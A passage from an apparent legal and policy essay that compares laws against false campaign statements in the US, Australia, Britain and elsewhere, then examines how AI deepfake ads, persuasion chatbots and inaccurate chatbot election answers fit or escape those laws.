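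The Ohio commission argued for intermediate scrutiny, but the Sixth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out political speech. It accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections. The law failed because it fitted that interest badly, for five reasons:

- The commission might not reach a final decision until after the vote, though its preliminary finding could do damage before it.
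- Nobody screened out frivolous complaints before the probable-cause hearing.
- The ban covered trivial falsehoods, even a lie about a candidate's shoe size.
- It applied to messengers, such as the company that was supposed to put up the group's billboard.
- It could hurt campaigns that had done nothing wrong while failing to help the victims of real lies in time.

A legislature could fix several of these problems by adding a materiality requirement like the one in Section 5, exempting billboard companies and having a lawyer read each complaint before anyone schedules a hearing. Timing is harder to fix because a careful investigation would end after the election, so an agency that rules before then must rely on thin evidence. This is probably less of a problem for fabricated footage, since an agency might establish within days that a candidate never said certain words, but it would be severe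 for a dispute like the one over the Affordable Care Act.

The Ohio Elections Commission's executive director said he had worked with Republican and Democratic lawyers on a false-statement law without criminal penalties, according to WYSU's *Republican-approved Ohio House budget erases commission that handles campaign finance cases* (2025), but the proposal did not advance in the legislature. Lawmakers instead abolished the commission from 1 January 2026. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Greenbook Ohio Elections Commission* records that a five-member panel inside the secretary of state's office replaced it. Legislative leaders appoint four of the five members, according to WYSU's *Panel in secretary of state's office that replaces Ohio Elections Commission* (2026), and Ohio elects its secretary of state on a party ticket. If the state revived its false-statement law, the people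 enforcing it would be closer to party politics than the old commissioners were.

### Minnesota and Washington

Minnesota copied much of Ohio's procedure, but instead of party appointees it used administrative law judges, who hear disputes involving state agencies, to decide cases. Its experience is therefore a partial test of whether a more neutral decision-maker solves the problem.

The Eighth Circuit's *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al* (2014) concerned the ballot-question provision of Minnesota's law. The provision made it a crime to take part in preparing or distributing false paid political advertising about the effect of a ballot question, either knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. Anyone could file a complaint, which one judge would assess first. A panel of three could then hold a full hearing and impose a penalty of up to $5,000. County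 prosecutors could act only after this process.

The plaintiffs were groups that campaigned against extra funding for public schools. They sued after their opponents accused them of breaking the law, according to Ballot Access News' *Eighth Circuit Reinstates Minnesota Lawsuit against Law Criminalizing False Statements*.

The court used an earlier fight over a $25.6 million school building bond as an example. Supporters of the bond filed a complaint about 17 statements in their opponents' material. A judge dismissed the challenges to 14 of them at the outset. After a month-long process, the panel dismissed the other three, including one over an opponent's claim that an architecture firm had tried to bribe him with baseball tickets. Neutral judges reached what looks like the right result, but the bond's opponents still had to spend that month defending themselves.

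The Eighth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny, on the ground that *Alvarez* did not involve political speech. It concluded that the law encouraged the kind of deception it was meant to prevent, because a campaign could smear an opponent just by filing a complaint. It also thought counter-speech would work at least as well. Minnesota argued that a correction may come too late when a lie appears in the last days of a campaign, and the court answered that the law would then come too late as well. That answer seems fair if the process takes a month, but it is a weak objection to a process that takes a day.

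There was little evidence of misuse in Minnesota itself. The court relied heavily on DeWine's account of Ohio and acknowledged that Minnesota's experience might be different. The prosecutor for Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, had never brought a criminal case under the law. The two appeals court rulings therefore rest largely on Ohio's record, and people who cite them as separate proof that such laws invite abuse are partly counting the same evidence twice.

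The Eighth Circuit's ruling against Minnesota's law is harder for lawmakers to work around than the Sixth Circuit's ruling. The Sixth Circuit listed defects that a new law could try to avoid, whereas the Eighth Circuit said that "no amount of narrow tailoring succeeds". The Supreme Court declined to hear Minnesota's appeal in March 2015, and Massachusetts's highest court struck down a similar law that year.

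Washington's case predates *Alvarez* and raises a different worry, about who appoints the people who enforce the law. In 2002 Marilou Rickert, a Green Party candidate for the state senate, sent voters a brochure saying that the incumbent, Tim Sheldon, had voted to close a facility for people with developmental disabilities. The facility was a camp, and it was not for people with developmental disabilities. The Spokesman-Review reported that Sheldon, a conservative Democrat, had voted against the state budget, largely because it authorized closing the camp.

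Sheldon complained to the state's Public Disclosure Commission and then won the election with about 79 percent of the vote. Months later the commission fined Rickert $1,000.

In *Rickert v. State, Public Disclosure Com'n* (2007), five of the Washington Supreme Court's nine justices voted to strike down the law. Four of them held that the government may not decide what is true in political debate. They noted that the governor appointed the commission's members, so a governor running for re-election could have appointees ruling on the other side's advertisements. They also objected that the law exempted what candidates said about themselves, so Sheldon could have lied without penalty about the same record that Rickert was penalized for misstating.

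Chief Justice Gerry Alexander cast the fifth vote but wrote separately that the other four had gone too far. He thought the state could punish false political statements that were defamatory, meaning that they damaged someone's reputation, and he objected only that this law also covered other statements. The legislature followed his approach in 2009 and narrowed the ban to defamatory statements.

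The facts of *Rickert* complicate the arguments of both sides. The brochure was wrong on a point that anyone could check in the legislative record, so officials were not enforcing a contested opinion. But the commission ruled too late to inform voters, and its ruling protected an incumbent who had won by a landslide.

### South Australia

South Australia's law has lasted for four decades. Mike Rann, a former premier of the state, recalled that the government of the 1980s hoped such policies would serve as templates for other states, according to Ng (2024), in *Truth in Political Advertising Laws*. Section 113 of the state's Electoral Act 1985 makes it an offence to authorise, cause or permit the publication of a misleading election advertisement. The offence has three elements, as ECSA's *Candidate Briefing Session* (2026), a presentation by the Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA),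 explains:

- the advertisement contains a statement that purports to be a statement of fact;
- the statement is inaccurate and misleading;
- it is so to a material extent.

This law is closer to Section 5 than the American campaign laws were. The offence requires materiality, but not proof that the advertiser knew the statement was false. The law covers only advertisements, not speeches or interviews.

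The electoral commissioner decides whether a complaint has merit and can ask the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement, publish a retraction, or both. Advertisers usually comply. If one refuses, the commissioner must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt in the state's Supreme Court before the court can order anything. The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for an organisation, according to ECSA. In an extreme case a court could void the election, but ECSA's *After the election* reports that nobody challenged the 2018 or 2022 results in court.

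South Australia's process also has no equivalent of the public hearing that did the most harm in Ohio, where a campaign could obtain a damaging announcement before anyone had decided what was true. Complainants in South Australia have to supply their own proof. The commission does no research for them and does not investigate complaints that lack substance.

In *Cameron v Becker* (1995), the main constitutional challenge to Section 113, the South Australian Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as a proportionate way to protect voters from deception. The case concerned a Labor television advertisement claiming that the Liberals, the state's main conservative party, would consider closing any school with fewer than 300 students, and that the state had 363 such schools. But the Liberal spokesman had said in a radio interview that the party would not be looking at schools of that size.

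An American court would probably not have reached that result. Australia's constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment. Australia's High Court has inferred a freedom of political communication from the constitution, but a law may restrict that freedom if the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim, a test much easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Even so, the High Court has revised its test several times since 1995. Section 113 also applies to anyone who "permits" publication, so a television station could be liable for a party's false claim, a possible weakness that the Sixth Circuit would recognise.

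Use of the law has grown. In *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?*, Farrell (2026) counts 63 objections in 2010, leading to two requests for removal, and 122 in 2022, leading to 12. ECSA's own figures cover complaints of all kinds. It received 379 in 2022, containing 222 alleged breaches of the Electoral Act. About 55 percent of the alleged breaches concerned misleading content, and ECSA substantiated 55 of the 222.

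About one in ten objections to misleading content succeeded in 2022, a lower rate than the share of Ohio cases that ended in a finding of a violation. Many failed complaints do not by themselves show that campaigns are abusing a law, and the burden a complaint places on the accused matters more.

ECSA's briefing does not divide its findings by party, so the evidence on even treatment comes from individual rulings, which have gone against both major parties. In 2022 Labor, then in opposition, advertised that ambulance ramping, in which ambulances queue outside full hospitals, was "worse than ever". Ambulances spent 1,522 hours waiting in February 2022, down from 2,868 the previous October. The commissioner made Labor withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction. SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims* reported that, in an earlier dispute, the commissioner found that both the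 Liberal leader and a Labor senator had misled voters. The senator retracted promptly, but the Liberal leader had not yet done so at the time of the report.

In 2024 a series of rulings went against the Liberals, who had claimed in by-election campaigns that the Labor government had introduced a "GP patient tax" and a "lettuce tax". The rulings could mean that the Liberals were making more false claims, that Labor was filing more complaints, or that the commissioner was harder on them. Distinguishing between these explanations would also require a list of the complaints that failed.

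The rulings have become campaign material. In a press release, the Premier of South Australia (2024), a Labor politician, said the independent umpire had found that the Liberals "lied". Section 113 requires only that a statement be inaccurate and misleading, so a breach need not be a lie. Ohio newspapers had similarly overstated findings of probable cause. Farrell, who is broadly sympathetic to the law, writes that parties have increasingly "weaponised" the commissioner's rulings.

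Supporters argue that the law compensates for this by making parties check their claims before publishing them. Farrell cites research in which former political staffers said that South Australian campaigns have a better tone than those elsewhere. This is plausible, but it is the impression of insiders, and there is no way to see how the same campaigns would have gone without the law. Enforcing the law also takes more work than the small staff suggests. The Australia Institute's *Truth in political advertising* (2024), from a think tank that campaigns for such laws, says ECSA needs only about five staff to handle all election complaints. But Farrell reports that past commissioners spent almost all their time on misleading advertising, and that the current one planned to double the staff investigating claims in 2026.

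Before the March 2026 election, the state added rules on AI-generated election advertisements. One bans an advertisement that shows a simulated person doing something the real person never did, unless that person consents in writing. Another requires a statement that AI generated the advertisement. The rules apply to content that AI has "wholly" generated. They would cover the candidate video if AI had produced all of it, but real footage with altered lip movements might fall outside them and leave the commissioner to rely on Section 113. On the day before the vote, Farrell knew of no objection or retraction under Section 113 in that campaign.

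### Canberra, Britain, New Zealand and Wales

By March 2026, the Australian Capital Territory, around Canberra, was the only other Australian jurisdiction to have adopted a law like South Australia's. The territory's law passed in 2020 and first applied to an election in October 2024. The politicians and party officials Ng (2024) interviewed described very few complaints. Labor had received three, the Liberals had made one, and a group of independents had made two. The commissioner upheld one, against a Labor advertisement that attributed an extreme statement about abortion to the Liberals' deputy leader. Labor governed the territory, so the ruling is a small sign of the commissioner's independence.

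Britain has mostly kept its advertising regulator out of politics. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the industry funds to enforce its own code, would act on the pill video but not the candidate video. Since 1999 the code has exempted advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. The industry reasoned that rulings would often arrive after the vote and that the main parties disagreed about accepting them. Ohio's experience suggests that the concern about timing was sound. Parliament separately bans political advertising on television and radio, so the exemption matters mainly for posters, leaflets and online advertisements.

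In Britain, the Representation of the People Act 1983 forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe them. In November 2010, two judges used it to void the election of Phil Woolas, a Labour MP, because his leaflets had falsely linked his opponent to extremists. Woolas had won by 103 votes six months earlier. The Act probably would not cover the candidate video, because a view on income tax is a political position, not a matter of personal character.

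New Zealand's advertising self-regulator, also called the Advertising Standards Authority, does hear complaints about party advertisements. Its code is lenient toward opinion, but advertisers must identify themselves, distinguish opinion from fact and be able to support their factual claims. The authority handles complaints faster during election campaigns. It cannot fine anyone, and relies on advertisers and media companies to withdraw advertisements it rules against. An American version would avoid the First Amendment problem that led a court to strike down Ohio's law, because the amendment restrains the government and not private industry bodies. But parties could ignore such a body more easily than a law.

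Wales has been moving towards a legal ban. In November 2025 its government introduced a bill that provided for rules against false or misleading statements of fact intended to affect a candidate's election. The bill came too late to apply to the Welsh election of May 2026.

### Four tests of even-handedness

A rule against political deception can fail to be even-handed in several ways, whether a legislature, a broadcaster or an AI company writes it. Four questions help to tell them apart:

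1. Who decides what is false?
2. Is the rule neutral between the sides as written?
3. Do the people who enforce it apply it evenly?
4. Can a speaker appeal before the vote?

Whoever rules on campaign statements should not owe the job to one of the candidates, which was the complaint about Washington's commission. How much judgement the job requires matters about as much. A partisan official could easily have found for or against Driehaus, but would struggle to find that ambulance waits were at a record high when the published figures showed otherwise.

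Neutral wording is the easiest of the four to check, because it only requires reading the rule. Ohio's law named no party and would pass. Washington's law also named no party, but it exempted what candidates said about themselves. This favoured self-praise over criticism, which tends to help candidates who have a record to promote.

It is harder to establish that the law is applied evenly. Lopsided results do not prove bias, because a fair enforcer will rule more often against a party that makes more false claims. A proper check would need the number of complaints against each party, the share upheld and a comparison of similar cases. Neither DeWine's brief nor ECSA's briefing provides this information, so the claim that South Australia treats its parties alike is reasonable but unproven.

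An appeal has to be fast to change what voters hear before the vote, but appeals in Ohio took from a year and a half to almost three years. South Australia's system is better because an advertiser who thinks the commissioner is wrong can refuse to withdraw the advertisement, and the state then has the burden of proof in court. But an advertiser who refuses in the final week of the campaign will face headlines about defying the commissioner, and a judge may not rule before polling day.

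## How AI-generated persuasion falls into the gap

The laws against campaign lies in Ohio, Minnesota and Washington were written for false statements that a person or committee made where opponents could see them. The candidate video fits that description. But AI output also reaches voters through firms that sell persuasion tools to campaigns, and through chatbots that voters consult on their own. Consumer protection law comes closest to covering the chatbots, because the voter asking the question is also the company's customer.

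### A campaign publishes an advertisement

In August 2026 Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, posted an AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke. In it, she appeared to say she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to "every illegal alien". She had said neither. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter at the end of September, and that he replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist".

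This is a real example of the candidate video. Van Orden is the speaker, and Section 5 does not cover the video because he was not selling anything. Using AI does not change that, just as using a camera would not.

Some AI advertisements might also not meet the legal test for deception. Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, ran advertisements showing his opponent at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". His campaign later removed them, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody". If reasonable viewers recognized it as parody, it did not mislead them. But Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that such advertisements can work even on viewers who know they are fake. Section 5 prohibits misleading people, so it would be poorly suited to stopping this kind of persuasion even if it covered politics.

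Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to numbers from the journalism institute Poynter cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The multiple is less informative than it looks because it implies a very small 2024 total of at most about $62,000.

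Spending on AI-made political ads rose quickly near the end of the cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 advertisements by 4 September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) later put the total at $137 million and reported that most AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Some of the increase may come from better tracking.

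None of these figures measures deception. Wesleyan's count includes advertisements that AI merely enhanced, and a harmless AI-generated image, such as a sunset, costs as much to broadcast as a fabricated confession. The partisan split matters more for the choice of remedy. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the advertisements in Deck's figures, so even a neutrally worded and fairly enforced rule against AI advertising would have restricted mainly one party in 2026.

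### A vendor sells the tool or the messages

Suppose a firm sells a campaign a chatbot that texts voters and argues for the candidate. The buyer is the campaign rather than the voters. If the firm promises without evidence that its chatbot wins over one in five undecided voters, it has a Section 5 problem much like the pill company's.

The FTC already brings cases over what companies promise about their AI products. In joint comments to the agency, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) list actions over the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written content, the performance of AI weapons screening, and the earnings promised to buyers of a conversational AI product. A false promise about persuasion would fit easily among these cases.

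The voter who receives the texts has bought nothing from the firm and isn't choosing a product. If the chatbot falsely says a candidate voted for a tax increase, that statement is about the candidate, not about something for sale. The FTC could name the firm as a defendant because it is a business, but the complaint would lack a deceptive claim about a product or service. The law therefore protects the campaign if the persuasion tool it bought doesn't work, but it doesn't protect voters whom the tool deceives.

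Automated messages also cause problems for laws aimed directly at political lies. The Ohio and Minnesota laws, like the *Sullivan* rule for defamation, required a knowing or reckless falsehood. A campaign that tells its chatbot to invent a vote knows the claim is false. But if the campaign tells it only to be as persuasive as possible, the chatbot may invent a vote that nobody at the campaign reads before a voter does. A plaintiff could argue that it is reckless to send out software known to make things up. That seems reasonable, though none of the rulings on campaign lies described earlier had to consider it.

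Section 5 would avoid the difficulty, since the FTC does not have to prove intent. But the FTC doesn't apply it to campaign speech.

### A voter asks a chatbot

Before the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, a liberal Democrat named Taylor asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for help with her ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that chatbots such as Claude are trained to avoid political answers that could expose biases. Taylor then asked more specifically for well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options that might stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member.

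Nothing in that account is deceptive. Taylor asked for tactical advice from a progressive standpoint and got it. But if the answer had included a vote that Raman never cast, the false statement would have come from a commercial product that Taylor had chosen to use, made by a company that advertises how good the product is. No campaign would have made the statement, and no vendor would have sold it to one.

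AI companies do make such claims. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (October 2026), OpenAI described its work to help people "access reliable voting information". ChatGPT had begun to draw on data from Democracy Works, which works with election officials to compile registration deadlines and polling places. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote two more claims that the FTC had collected. xAI marketed its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", and Anthropic described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

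These are claims about a product, made to potential users, and accuracy is a large part of why anyone would use it. If a claim is false or has no reasonable basis, Section 5 can apply. State law may also apply. Someone who pays for a chatbot for personal use is acquiring a service, so they could meet California's definition of a consumer, which excludes someone watching the candidate video.

The false answer itself, which attributes an invented vote to Raman, is a statement about Raman. It proposes no sale, and under *Bolger* the company's profit from keeping Taylor as a user would not be enough to make the answer commercial speech. The three groups draw the same line, writing that Section 5 "reaches representations about products, not the content of expressive products".

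On that view, a regulator would have to use false answers as evidence that a company had misdescribed its chatbot. A single false answer would be weak evidence, because a company that claims its chatbot is reliable isn't promising that it will never be wrong, but a pattern of false answers might be much stronger evidence.

The largest test of that pattern in the midterms covered seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes how researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to the products for 63 competitive races, collecting 151,872 answers by late October. Among answers about how to vote, sampled in October:

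- 13.9 percent were outdated or wrong on a stated fact;
- 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day;
- the share outdated or wrong was a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

On voting questions, 32 percent of attempts in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

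Other tests report higher figures, partly because they count different things. A study described in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) classed nearly a third of voting answers as incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer is not necessarily wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots prepare guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The companies behind both chatbots had promoted partnerships to supply trusted election information. Schaul and Duncan also cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

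A company would probably argue that "accurate" is puffery, or that it warns users about mistakes. The puffery argument looks weak for voting deadlines, which have one right answer that a company can check. The warning might help, but the FTC's position on fine print suggests that it would not always be enough.

The company has a much better defence when the falsehood started elsewhere. On 20 October the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) traced the firm's numbers into chatbots' answers about 15 midterm races. Major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had also picked them up. It would be harsh to read a general promise of accuracy as a promise to catch a fraud that got past specialists.

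Slanted answers are harder to deal with than false ones. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to four chatbots, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. But 90 percent failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Much of the gap must depend on Forum AI's view of what counts as bias and which sources are good. A company could dispute that view, whereas it could not dispute the date of an election. Gardner's test is weak evidence on whether chatbots treat the parties alike, because it included popular attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races but no matching set for Republicans.

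### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

Punishing the AI's answer instead of the advertising would raise First Amendment questions. AI adds few new ones for campaign advertisements and vendors' messages, because a campaign is speaking through a tool. No campaign is involved in Taylor's conversation, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI's answer is anyone's speech.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the developer is the speaker of an AI model's output. Developers choose the text a model learns from. They reward some kinds of answer over others, often using people's ratings, and write standing instructions for the model. The groups compare these choices to those in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's decisions about which posts to display, and how, as protected expression. They also point out that the Court protects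 video games, even though their content varies with what the player does.

They also argue that users have a First Amendment right to receive information, regardless of who or what supplies it, and that users contribute their own prompts and instructions.

Mei also thinks that current doctrine protects AI-generated content, and traces this to a change in the Supreme Court's approach since the 1970s. In Mei's account, the Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information towards protecting editorial autonomy, meaning a speaker's control over what it publishes. That shift helps companies whose products select and arrange words.

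Peter Salib, a law professor, took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that when a model generates text, no person is communicating that text to anybody. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida gave this view some support in a preliminary ruling unrelated to elections. The suit was against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, over the suicide of a teenage boy. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights.

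The comparison with *Moody* works better for deliberate choices than for accidents. A company that trains its chatbot not to recommend candidates has made an editorial decision, but when a chatbot invents a Missouri Senate race, it is hard to see whose opinion that expresses. The argument from users' rights is stronger because it doesn't require the developer to have intended to express anything.

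The three groups' most effective comparison is with newspapers. Readers pay for a newspaper partly because it promises to report the truth, yet few people would accept a federal agency ordering it to correct its slant or print a disclaimer. The comparison seems right for a chatbot's account of a candidate's economic record, but it is less convincing when the chatbot is giving a voter registration deadline.

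Even a clear ruling that chatbot output is not speech would leave a gap. The government could regulate false answers without satisfying strict scrutiny, but Section 5 would still require a deceptive practice in commerce, and the invented vote would still be a statement about Raman. Closing the gap would require a new law.

### What the persuasion experiments found

The case for a new law depends partly on how well AI persuades. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants. People who read messages written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots, changed their attitudes more than a control group did, even on polarized subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

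Conversation might work better, since the software can answer objections. The largest study of it is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Further training aimed at persuasion made the models as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them as much as 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect.

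The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. The researchers checked 466,769 of the factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign could therefore order the most persuasive version of the vendor's chatbot and get more false statements without ever asking for a lie. A law that requires knowledge of the falsehood would be hard to enforce against that campaign.

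*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that randomly assigned people to talk with a model arguing for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around ten points. The researchers describe the effects as larger than those usually found for video advertisements.

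In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Even a neutral rule against false claims by persuasive chatbots might therefore affect one side more than the other.

Work on a newer model supports the same finding on persuasion and adds a possible defence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in one experiment and one of fifteen political topics with Grok 4.5 in the other. The model nearly always argued against the participant's starting position. Among participants who received no warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and Rand caution that this shift doesn't measure persuasion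 alone, because people who start near one end of a scale tend to move back towards the middle when asked again, whatever they have heard.

The comparison between groups is more reliable. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48 percent. Also telling people which side the model would argue made no significant further difference, and the warning did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally.

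Not every study finds that conversation or tailoring helps. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customized and interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. A vendor that charges extra for personal tailoring should perhaps check its evidence before advertising that tailored messages persuade better.

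### From attitudes to votes

A four-point shift on an attitude scale does not mean a four-point swing in an election, because a likely Trump voter whose opinion of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. Participants in these experiments also agreed to have the conversation, usually for pay, and heard from one side without interruption. Outside an experiment, a voter may ignore a campaign's text message or hear from the other campaign an hour later.

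The models also had instructions to persuade. The experiments therefore indicate fairly well what a vendor's chatbot might do with a willing listener, but they are a poor guide to an ordinary session with ChatGPT or Claude, where error is the better-documented problem.

A week after the midterms, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) wrote in *Inside AI's election news diet* that AI had not decided many votes, a judgement they thought uncontroversial. This was an early impression rather than a measurement, and AI's effect on votes would be very hard to measure. But the $187 million that campaigns spent is not evidence against their judgement, because the amount spent doesn't show whether it changed votes.

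Small effects can still matter in a close race, such as the one Phil Woolas won in Britain by 103 votes. The experiments are good evidence that AI persuasion could tip a race that close, though they provide no evidence that it routinely decides elections.

### Whether counter-speech still works

Six justices in *Alvarez* relied on counter-speech. The main difficulty with this is O'Connor's point that a fake can work on people who know it is fake. A correction only tells those viewers what they already know. The most familiar objection, that AI makes fabrication easy, is probably the weakest. AI lets a campaign produce a fake video in an afternoon, but it also makes replying easier. Cooke knew about the video because Van Orden posted it publicly under his own name, and her campaign could tell reporters that she had never said the words.

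Many people worry about personally tailored messages. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes a long-running dispute over whether different groups respond differently to the same message, but adds that most scholars accept that tailoring persuades. The cost of profiling people and writing to each of them used to limit the practice, and language models remove much of that cost. Hackenburg's and Argyle's results suggest that the extra persuasion is small. Tailoring may matter more because it spreads the evidence of what a campaign said across many voters. If a campaign sends ten thousand voters ten thousand different claims, its opponent cannot answer them with one advertisement.

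The most serious problem is that chatbot conversations are private. Alvarez lied at a public meeting, and Marilou Rickert's brochure was a fixed text that her opponent could obtain. When a chatbot invents a vote by Raman, Raman never learns that she has something to deny. Taylor, the only other party to the conversation, is unlikely to recognize the claim as false, because she asked the question without knowing the answer.

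Outsiders can partly make up for this by putting the same questions to the chatbots, as Gardner's researchers and The Washington Post did. Their published results are a form of counter-speech and may push companies to improve. But they appear weeks after the conversations and cannot reach the particular people who got a wrong deadline. Outsiders also cannot easily test a vendor's chatbot that talks only to voters on a campaign's list.

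The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments is the best evidence that counter-speech can work in private conversations, because it worked without anyone knowing in advance what the model would claim. But it left about half of the effect in place. People also saw it immediately before the conversation, and a campaign that has paid for a persuasive chatbot has no reason to put a warning there.

Warnings can also make true claims less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. It was instructed to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence. People who thought the chatbot had a political bias were harder to persuade. A rival who wants voters to disbelieve a chatbot can therefore accuse it of bias without showing that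 anything it told them was wrong.

Private AI conversations weaken the argument that the public can be left to sort out political lies by itself. If anything, they strengthen the other argument in *Alvarez*, that officials could punish falsehood selectively, because an agency policing what chatbots tell voters about candidates would need some way to read what voters had asked.

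## Other laws that still reach deceptive AI election material

Several older laws apply to AI election material. Most punish something narrower than falsehood, such as posing as a rival's campaign or phoning people without their consent, and almost none cover the candidate video.

### Speaking in a rival's name

The Federal Election Campaign Act contains two bans on "fraudulent misrepresentation", which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces in civil cases. The impersonation ban prohibits candidates, their employees and agents, and organizations they control from falsely claiming to speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The fundraising ban prohibits anyone from falsely claiming to represent a candidate or party to solicit contributions.

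The impersonation ban applies to the kind of committee behind the candidate video, and the video damages the rival. It is less clear whether fabricating footage of a rival counts as purporting to speak for that rival. In ordinary English it might, since the committee wrote the words and released them in the rival's voice. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC for a rule treating such fabrication as impersonation. The rule would have covered deliberately false AI content from candidates and their agents, unless it was clearly labeled as AI-made.

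The petition drew more than 2,000 comments. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* describes a dispute over AI-generated images that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former infectious-disease official. Public Citizen cited the images as a reason for a rule. The Republican National Committee replied that the Act forbids impersonation rather than deception in general, so the images were lawful as long as the DeSantis campaign did not impersonate Trump or claim to act for his campaign.

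On 19 September 2024 the FEC voted not to write the rule and instead adopted an interpretive rule, which explains existing law without binding campaigns. Under this guidance the statute is "technology neutral", meaning it covers AI-assisted media just as it covers forged signatures and altered documents (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). But The Regulatory Review points out that the guidance does not specify whether a deepfake of a candidate's words or actions is a fraudulent misrepresentation. The FEC left that to be decided in individual cases.

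In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, the FEC's Republican chairman argued that a campaign breaks the impersonation ban only if it deceives people about who is speaking. In the 2000 election, for example, a Republican congressional campaign in California mailed a letter attacking its Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. It named the true sender only in very small print on the back flap, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. In 1993, by contrast, the FEC found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed invented statements to a candidate but identified its real source. Cooksey thought a deepfake of an opponent fell well outside the statute and was closer to defamation.

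On that reading, a line naming the committee would probably protect the candidate video, even without a label saying that the footage was fake. Derrick Van Orden, who posted the fabricated video of Rebecca Cooke under his own name, would have a similar defence. The ban would apply much more clearly if a campaign posted the footage from an account made to look like the rival's.

Two Democratic commissioners were more positive. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) wrote that the guidance gave campaigns the clarity they had sought, though they called it "a small piece of the puzzle". But Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, thought the FEC could have issued a rule before the November election if it had moved faster, and could at least have explained what counts as misrepresentation and how much a disclaimer matters. Her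 criticism seems fair, because a campaign lawyer who read the guidance would still not know whether the candidate video was legal.

The impersonation ban covers only candidates and people working for them, so even a broad reading would not cover independent political committees and other outside groups. Public Citizen accepted this limit.

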